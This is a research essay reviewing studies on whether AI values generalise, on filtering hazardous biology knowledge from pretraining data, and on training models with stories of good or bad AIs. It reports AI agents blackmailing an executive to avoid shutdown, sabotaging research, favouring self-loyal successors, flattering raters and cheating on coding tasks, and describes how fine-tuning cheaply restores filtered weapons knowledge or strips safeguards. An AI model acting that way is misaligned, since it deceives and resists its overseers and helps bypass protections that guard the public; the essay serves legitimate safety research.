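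*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* attributes the difference to the feedback a system gets. A model might wrongly learn that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. If it uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation works badly, which gives the system a reason to find and correct the error. A model might also learn to value making people dependent on it because its raters rewarded flattery. It might notice that it has this value, but nothing goes wrong for it as a result, and it would use its existing values to judge whether to change.

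The essay also argues that almost any data improves a model's abilities. A developer who meant to train a model on weather records but used Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still get a more knowledgeable model. Values improve only when people target the feedback precisely. If that is right, a larger corpus adds to a system's abilities more or less automatically, but the system's values depend on a small part of the data that people have to get right.

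More data could even make values worse. According to the essay, a model with truly good values would not get the best score in training, because it would pass up chances to tell raters what they wanted to hear. In the formula, the intended solution would then have the larger error. A difference of only 0.001 would add 1,000 to its penalty after a million examples, far more than the difference in complexity could offset in the example above. Fixing this would take better judgements rather than more of the same quality, which is a good argument for learners that need few of them.

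Millidge takes the opposite view from Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the companion to his essay on synthetic data. He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, and points out that young children know what they want long before they can get it. He thinks people rarely get into trouble by mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. He also notes that reward models are often just a small addition to a large language model, which suggests values are easy to learn once a system understands the world.

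The experiments on preference data only partly support this last point. Asghari and colleagues used a single simple layer to turn the language model's internal state into a score, and for most of their methods a more elaborate layer did no better. But they also trained the large network beneath that layer, so the learning was not confined to the layer itself. Millidge himself accepts that a system trained directly against a reward model might find and exploit the reward model's errors, and says he doesn't fully understand how training puts values into an agent.

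Most of Millidge's evidence concerns whether a system can recognise good outcomes, and Soares doesn't dispute that it can. He expects systems to keep improving at answering moral questions, but doubts that they will act on the answers.

Millidge's argument could still apply to goals. If pretraining has already given a model a good concept of human values, later training only has to connect its behaviour to that concept, and the intended solution becomes much simpler. In the example above, reducing the complexity of B from 100 to 20 would let it overtake A after about 9,100 examples instead of 104,000, and would also make it simpler than C. But a pretrained model also has a good concept of what raters like to hear. Connecting its behaviour to that concept would be about as simple and would fit the raters' judgements at least as well. Which concept the model's behaviour ends up connected to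 depends on whether the training data include enough cases where doing right and pleasing the rater require different behaviour, and whether the raters judge those cases correctly.

There is now some evidence that trained values can carry over to situations unlike the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning, using 5% of the data to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model trained on the usual data with the same computing power. The model rewarded for these traits did better on 44 of 53 tests unlike its training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

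In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers instead left health and science out of the 5%, the model improved on health tests. Memorising good answers for each subject would be a poor explanation for these results, which suggest that a small share of targeted data can improve behaviour beyond the subjects it covers. Researchers using model spec midtraining hope for a similar effect.

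The results do not show that the model acquired one general disposition to be good. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests correlated only weakly, at about 0.11 on average, so a model that did well on one test often did poorly on another. The tests also covered only situations that people had thought of and could grade.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that good behaviour stays confined to the subjects where a model learned it. It has less bearing on Soares's prediction, which concerns systems that become far more capable than they were when their developers tested them. For the same reason, bad behaviour in today's models gives his prediction little support. He expects scores on alignment tests to rise before systems become that capable, and admits that this makes his view inconvenient to check. He says he might change his mind if systems passed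 certain levels of ability without such a failure, but does not specify the levels.

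## Does leaving data out keep knowledge out?

Researchers can test what a model knows much more easily than what it values. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is therefore the clearest test of whether developers can control a model by choosing its data.

AI companies already filter their training data, but they disclose little about how. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI reused an earlier model's filters for gpt-oss. In the same article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, called the big companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Some developers have not yet built filters for particular dangers. The team behind Beam, a language model from late 2026, removed duplicates, personal data and sexual material, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for future work. Most of the public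 evidence on whether filtering works comes from research models.

### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented training-data filters. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted to stop a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The filter first searched the whole corpus for technical terms that a language model had picked out from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in without further checks. Searching for words takes little compute, but it is crude, because an article telling people to cover their coughs may well mention pathogens.

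A classifier then checks the documents that the word list has flagged. In this case it was a small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, that estimated how likely each document was to contain hazardous material. The software removed every document whose estimate was above a chosen threshold. The word list flagged 8.4% of pretraining documents. With the threshold at 50%, just under 1% of pretraining documents were removed, so the classifier rated nearly nine in ten of the flagged documents as probably harmless. For their main models the researchers chose stricter settings, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

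The last step is to replace what the filter removed. In midtraining, the team used flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on about as much science as before. Without this step, a model might do badly on hazardous questions only because it had trained on less biology overall.

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which a million are hazardous. A classifier that catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others will remove 950,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. It will also leave 50,000 hazardous documents in the corpus. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document catches more of the hazardous ones but also removes more harmless text, much of it on related subjects, such as medicine, that a useful model needs to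 know well.

It is also hard to predict which classifier will make a good filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using test documents written by a model. The best was a large model given written instructions on what counted as harmful, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Running it on a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team used it to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the resulting data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the less compute-intensive classifier alone worked better. The researchers suspect that real web documents differed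 too much from the artificial ones in the test.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien, Casper and their colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. For a third, they filtered the pretraining data in the same way but used the classifier to review flagged midtraining documents, and so removed only 5% of midtraining documents.

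The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. Such tests are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that showed the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

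| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Classifier added in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which could explain part of the remaining advantage. General ability hardly changed, although filtering with the word list alone lowered the general knowledge score by nearly two points. The unfiltered model lacked expert knowledge, so the experiment shows that filtering can remove a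 modest amount of knowledge from a fairly weak model.

Chen and colleagues got a smaller effect. Their filter reduced accuracy on a test of weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

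### Relearning the subject

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so a safeguard has to withstand further training. O'Brien's team trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens about the removed subject, in 10,000 steps. The models improved, but O'Brien described them in a forum summary of the results as "still well below" the unfiltered model. The extra training was only about 1/1,800 of the original 550 billion tokens, but it was still some 230 million words on a single subject.

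The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining. It trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any tampering, it did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working under further training, even on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. Training on the same text did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the post-training safeguards.

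Millidge's explanation of jailbreaks probably applies here too, since post-training safeguards usually hide knowledge without removing it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) demonstrates this with geography. Two models trained to refuse certain questions refused all 159 of them, including one about the capital of Canada. When the right answer appeared in a list of options, they still picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

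Ten thousand steps is a good result compared with other safeguards, but it would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien's team say that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. A model's need for data protects people by making an attacker obtain this material. A more sample-efficient model could learn the subject from less material that the filter missed, and would need less to relearn it.

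### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering gave almost no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. The filtered models had learned to read and reason from the rest of the corpus, so they could use facts supplied in the prompt.

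A single page in the prompt can supply knowledge that was left out of a model's training data. This matters as much as the resistance to retraining, because many models now search the web while they work. Millidge predicted that a model that had never seen a behaviour would be impossible to jailbreak. For factual knowledge, the experiment supports his prediction as long as the model has to rely on its memory.

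O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the same tool directly, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a fact that anybody can look up and understand. It is less reassuring if the information is scattered over dozens of specialist papers and the user needs the model to find them, interpret them and work out how they fit together.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But no model withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

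An Anthropic employee who works on misuse later gave similar reasons for the company's decision not to rely on data filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that removing only very specific information had little effect on what models could do, and that removing enough to matter would probably have meant losing much ordinary biology and chemistry. The employee expected the problem to grow as models did more of their own research with tools, and said the company preferred classifiers that screen conversations, but gave no measurements. A researcher who had worked on filtering replied that the statement was hard to interpret without knowing how careful the filter was, or whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with harmless biology.

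A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from this limit by offering the public a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge and giving vetted scientists the same model with access to a restricted database.

### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents discards a lot of good text and misses hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short quotations in English web pages. They therefore tried to remove only the relevant words. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

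A small classifier labelled every token in the corpus as medical or not. The software then replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it. On medical text, the largest model performed as if it had been trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, it performed as if trained with one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

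Filtering requires accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when the researchers added even a few more errors, the filter became much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing far more text and training a larger model on what remained, but this made the model somewhat worse at everything. Their labels also came from AI models much more capable than the ones they were training, and a company building the most capable model in the world has no better model to label its data.

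Rathi and Radford also found that a model ignorant of a subject can learn to refuse questions about it, contrary to a common worry. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining many other questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think refusal is easy for a token-filtered model because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to discuss one and refuse the other.

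### Larger models

The largest model in these public experiments has 6.9 billion weights, while the biggest commercial models have hundreds of billions. Up to 6.9 billion weights, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, because larger models learn more from the unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found it for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data reduced ability on those proteins more in larger models, up to 3 billion weights.

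Further training can close even a wide gap cheaply. In the protein experiment, training on the removed material restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $80 of computing. The larger models learned faster at each step but started further behind, so they needed more data overall. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They treat that run as having reversed the safeguard, although *Deep Ignorance* itself reports that the retrained models remained well below the unfiltered one.

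*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports an even faster recovery. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with a billion weights, then trained it on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book, it predicted held-out medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The 300-million-token figure in *Deep Ignorance* comes from a different test, answering expert questions. Much of the skill in predicting a medical paper probably lies in its vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas answering expert questions takes particular facts, each of which has to be in the new material.

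Glarou and Jaggi then tried to make the model take longer to learn the missing subject. At every fiftieth step of pretraining, they reversed the usual adjustment on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as after filtering alone, with little damage to its knowledge of other subjects. The advantage was threefold in the smallest model and grew with model size. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is only about 20 books. Removing knowledge completely may not be enough either, since *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that a model with no information about a subject in its weights can still learn it quickly.

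Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to avoid training a separate model for each set of permitted subjects. The method, developed with the company AE Studio, adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology texts, for example, changes only the virology group, which the developer can later delete. In models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deletion worked about as well as filtering the training data. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. The control still depends on sorting the data, because the developer has to label each text before training the model on it.

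### Facts, skills and dispositions

Filtering has worked best at withholding facts. Skills are harder to withhold because a model can build them from other material. In the protein experiment, models were tested on predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The largest model trained without viral sequences still improved over smaller versions by about a third as much as the unfiltered model did, presumably because it had learned something about proteins in general. On non-viral proteins, it improved with size as much as the unfiltered model.

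Like Millidge's critics, commenters on O'Brien's summary thought that capable models would work out what had been left out of their training data, in this case dangerous knowledge. A model that has never read about bombs might still use general physics and chemistry to work out how to make a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the science or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would make the model much less useful. The commenter who made this argument added in 2025 that models were bad at such invention, which is less reassuring now. None of the filtering experiments tested the argument, because their models were too weak to do much original reasoning.

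Filtering training data will be harder for computer security than for biology, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing it. O'Brien hopes to filter out knowledge of how to attack computer systems while keeping ordinary programming ability, but admits this may be difficult. If it works, it would help with oversight, because many of the measures for containing an untrustworthy AI are computer security measures.

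*Deep Ignorance* also tested an idea close to Millidge's proposal to teach models false information. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the hazardous papers to insert errors, then added the altered versions to midtraining. This did not reliably suppress the knowledge, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with the subject enough to help them guess, and that errors invented separately for each paper did not form a coherent false belief.

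Dispositions, such as a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests, seem hardest to remove by filtering. In two earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, after both had received safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a disposition does not depend on precise information from a few documents, and that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

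This matters for proposals to filter writing about AI itself. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work, hoping to make models less able and less inclined to do so. If O'Brien's team are right about dispositions, such a filter might keep a model ignorant of how a particular monitoring system works without making it any more honest.

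## Do values taught by early training data last?

Developers who want an honest model usually train for honesty during post-training. Some researchers have tried to start earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text, hoping that values learned alongside everything else will be harder to remove.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to teach models values during pretraining. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues labelled pretraining text according to how well it matched human preferences. In 2025, Maini and colleagues made a family of models called SafeLM by filtering web pages, having a model rewrite unsafe ones as safer narratives, adding examples of refusals and moral education, and tagging harmful text. Minder's team tested SafeLM and found it hard to jailbreak but overcautious. It refused a third of harmless requests,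 about twice as many as their own models did.

### Training on stories about AI

Much of what people have written about AI describes machines that deceive people or escape their control. A model learns from this text to predict how an AI will behave, and its developers then train it to answer as one. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a model predicts from an AI assistant. They suspected that accounts of treacherous machines make this prior worse, and so partly cause the behaviour they describe.

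To find out, they trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. One was trained on an ordinary corpus. For another, software removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 as evil. The team replaced the removed text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, by repeating other documents. The remaining two models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. These documents looked like news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts or film plots, and explained why the AI had chosen one action over another.

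The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make one that appears faithful to them but is loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always offers something useful for many different aims, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published work on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

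| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for good behaviour. Bad examples removed that preference on the matched questions but made no difference on the held-out ones. Good examples had a large effect on both. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good examples help than that bad ones do harm, although removing writing about AI also helped.

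These results don't support relying only on a filter for writing about AI, such as the one Chen and colleagues suggested, since removing nearly a tenth of the corpus helped less than adding good examples equal to 1% of it. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples to unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered data contained almost no examples of an AI facing a serious decision, whereas the good examples often showed one considering a harmful action and rejecting it. They still think filters could be useful for narrower material, such as descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

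The differences remained after post-training. All the models were trained on the same example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, while the model with good examples made them 9% of the time. Even the model with bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model has already learned to represent clearly. Post-training made the model with good examples slightly worse, perhaps because the safety conversations dealt mostly with toxic content and misuse by people, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by the AI.

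The good examples did not have to come early. Adding them only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, led to 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, against 13.2% when the team added them throughout. Developers could therefore try the method on an existing model with little extra training. However, the method lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four percentage points, and in one version the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%.

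All this evidence comes from short questions with two answers. Even the held-out questions had the same format and sort of subject as the others. The models were too weak to carry out long tasks with tools, the team trained each version only once, and post-training included no reinforcement learning. Good examples in pretraining also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### The same documents in a larger model

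In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same number of bad ones and gave a third copy neither. They then put all three through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. They left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

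As expected, the copy trained on good examples did best on the questions from Tice and colleagues, and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. The gaps between the copies were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three chose the aligned answer much more often than the original models had.

The ranking did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. The researchers ran seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tended to draw out deception. On five of the seven, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same, and on every test both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good documents. When the models worked as agents and could secretly break rules or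 cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

If stories about bad AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the model is probably not just imitating the characters. OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation, but suggest that both kinds of document make AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject, which might help a model learn good behaviour faster in later training. A less welcome possibility they raise is that such documents make a model better at recognising tests. More reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on both the chat and the agent tests, even though none of it was safety training.

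### Teaching reasons

Two months later, Anthropic reported much better results. Its research began with a fictional test in which an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. The paper argues that when the model had tools and faced a dilemma, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. The paper's related test about sabotaging research fits this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

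The team therefore tried to change what the model expected of AIs. Before post-training, they trained it on synthetic documents that discussed Claude's constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on fiction about AIs that acted in line with the constitution. The stories did not target blackmail. Many showed a character calmly handling an awkward conversation while a narrator described its thoughts. A large, well-made set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens.

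The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on the constitution documents, then ran the same reinforcement learning on all four. The versions that started with better values kept their lead and continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning tasks all rewarded harmless behaviour, so they encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

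In the same research, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average misbehaviour rate of 22% on three tests. Post-training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios, in which an AI always resisted temptation, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

A different dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In one, the user is responsible for protecting a power grid against hackers and wonders whether to let automatic defences do more without human approval. The model has no tools and nothing to gain, so the examples look very little like the blackmail test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to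 fit the constitution more closely. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% without this step and about 1% with it.

This is some of the best evidence that the content of value training matters more than the amount. It also shows why a low score on a familiar test can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios resembling the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

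Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewarded cheating. They cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they did not test, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. They also found that models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe themselves, which suggests that a model can know the constitution without fully acting from it.

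Anthropic's public explanation was more definite. The company said it believed the original source of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Euronews, 2026). The experiments don't establish this. They show that good stories reduce blackmail, but that might happen whatever had caused it. Training a model without the bad stories would be a more direct test. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues comes closest, but it was much smaller and answered much simpler questions.

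### Why the two companies' results differ

The amount of text doesn't explain the difference in results, because Anthropic's largest set of documents was about the same size as OpenAI's. The results also overlap more than the headlines suggest. Blackmail was one of two chat tests on which OpenAI's documents made a substantial difference, and the only one on which good documents clearly did better than bad ones. On blackmail alone, OpenAI's experiment would look like a modest replication of Anthropic's.

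OpenAI and Anthropic used quite different documents. OpenAI used scenarios about many fictional AIs, each making a particular choice. Anthropic described one character in detail, explained the reasons behind its values, and then trained the model to answer as that character. A model might easily learn that AIs in a certain kind of story tell the truth without applying this to its own work on a coding task.

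Later training differed as well. Anthropic followed the documents with training that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's later training rewarded only correct answers. Values taught early may last only if later training supports them. If so, the two results are compatible, but OpenAI's is more worrying because companies now do a lot of reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics.

The choice of tests may also have favoured Anthropic. Its researchers kept the blackmail test out of the training data, but they tracked the blackmail rate while comparing many sets of documents. Picking the set that does best on a test makes the test a less independent check, even if no document mentions the test's subject. OpenAI's team took an existing set of documents and applied a wide range of tests, including several they had already used for other purposes.

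Anthropic and OpenAI could settle much of this by exchanging materials. If Anthropic's documents still improved behaviour after OpenAI's reasoning training, the documents' content would be the likely explanation, and if they no longer did, the likely explanation would be the later training.

### Returning to pretrained behaviour

Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail assumes that a model goes back to what it learned in pretraining when later training has not prepared it for a situation. This fits the finding in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models hold on to their larger datasets more firmly. The researchers compare a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, a stiff spring stretches less than a weak one. A large dataset acts like a stiff spring, so that when further training disturbs the model,

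size of dataset × change in how well the model fits it ≈ the same for every dataset

If a developer used 100 times as much text for pretraining as for alignment, a little further training should therefore damage the alignment about 100 times as much as it damages what the model learned in pretraining. The researchers say the main theoretical weakness of this derivation is its assumption about how text is distributed.

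In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. In every comparison, training a model back towards the original was easier than training it further away, although the difference was sometimes very small.

In another experiment, they trained models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given the most positive or safe examples scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lowest. Some of this fall is ordinary learning, since the second set taught the opposite behaviour. The better evidence for reversion is that the decline was steep at first and slowed as the models neared their behaviour before any fine-tuning.

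Other evidence suggests that post-training changes models less deeply than pretraining does. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites research showing that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. But reversion is hard to demonstrate in realistic conditions. The researchers who trained the four models on stories about AI first reported that further training on harmless coding and quiz questions had brought back misaligned behaviour, but they withdrew this claim after a test with about a hundred times as much data.

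### Values from the first token

If models do return to what they learned first, developers should teach the intended values early in training. Minder and colleagues tried this with a corpus of 500 billion tokens. They had a model insert first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents, including every document that a classifier rated as harmful. Each comment responded to the text before it, guided by a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about half a percent to the corpus. A model trained on this corpus learned what harmful text looks like and, at the same time, how the intended assistant would respond to it.

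The team compared a model trained on the comments throughout pretraining with one trained on the same comments only in the final stage. Both had 3 billion weights and the same post-training. The team tested them on moral dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated trial results for a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report this or keep the drug available to patients. Across these dilemmas, the model trained on the comments throughout preferred the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the other model. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the other model ranked learning and creativity highest.

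For resistance to jailbreaks, late comments worked at least as well as early ones. This may explain why Tice and colleagues found so little benefit in starting early, since their questions closely resembled their documents, just as jailbreak tests resemble the refusals that post-training teaches. Minder's dilemmas were less like anything in training. Late training may be enough for behaviour that a developer can demonstrate directly, while values that must carry over to new situations may need to be taught earlier. Only one experiment supports the suggestion about values. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights and a fifth of the data, the advantage of early comments on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage grows with scale, but two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

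Values taught early also lasted better through further training. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models showed weaker values, but the values remained stronger in models that had seen the comments early. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak, and the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data restored most of what the models had lost, which suggests that developers can prevent much of this damage by including a small number of safety examples in later training.

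On the dilemmas, the early comments helped only when the post-training examples expressed the same character. When post-training used ordinary answers from public datasets, the model did not connect the character from pretraining with its role as an assistant. A developer would therefore need to control both stages. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, and the models were so small that the researchers had to compare the probabilities the models assigned to each option instead of observing their behavior.

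Lasting values can be a problem for oversight. A company that discovers a mistake in the values it taught during post-training can repeat that stage fairly cheaply. If it taught those values from the start of pretraining and they are hard to remove, it may have to retrain the whole model to correct them.

### Conflicting examples

Ordinary training on chemistry or coding has nothing to do with values, but some later data will conflict with what the developer taught earlier, for instance when a reward or a careless example favours the wrong behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of such conflicts in models with up to 110 billion weights.

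One experiment used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which shares out work fairly and never mentions cost. Others first trained on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. Both groups then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the two approaches gave the same answer, so only the earlier documents could determine which approach a model adopted. When the approaches later disagreed, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the others. Li and colleagues had seen a similar effect with documents about a model spec.

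The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite approach. The model trained on the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. These few examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The change happened in both directions, and the charter existed only in the experiment, so this was not simply a return to pretrained habits. The examples probably had so much influence because they showed exactly the decision that the test measured.

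In conversation, the charter model could still describe the rules, and its answers expressed a preference for following them as often as before. A developer who checked its values by asking about them would have noticed nothing wrong.

The documents also gave only limited help with rules that later training never demonstrated. In another experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those clauses without showing an AI following them. This is discouraging because the main appeal of teaching values early is that it might cover situations nobody can demonstrate.

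Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a model with 26 billion weights, charter documents raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after training on ordinary examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task. When the researchers let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew. These results fit the idea that OpenAI's documents lost their effect because of later training.

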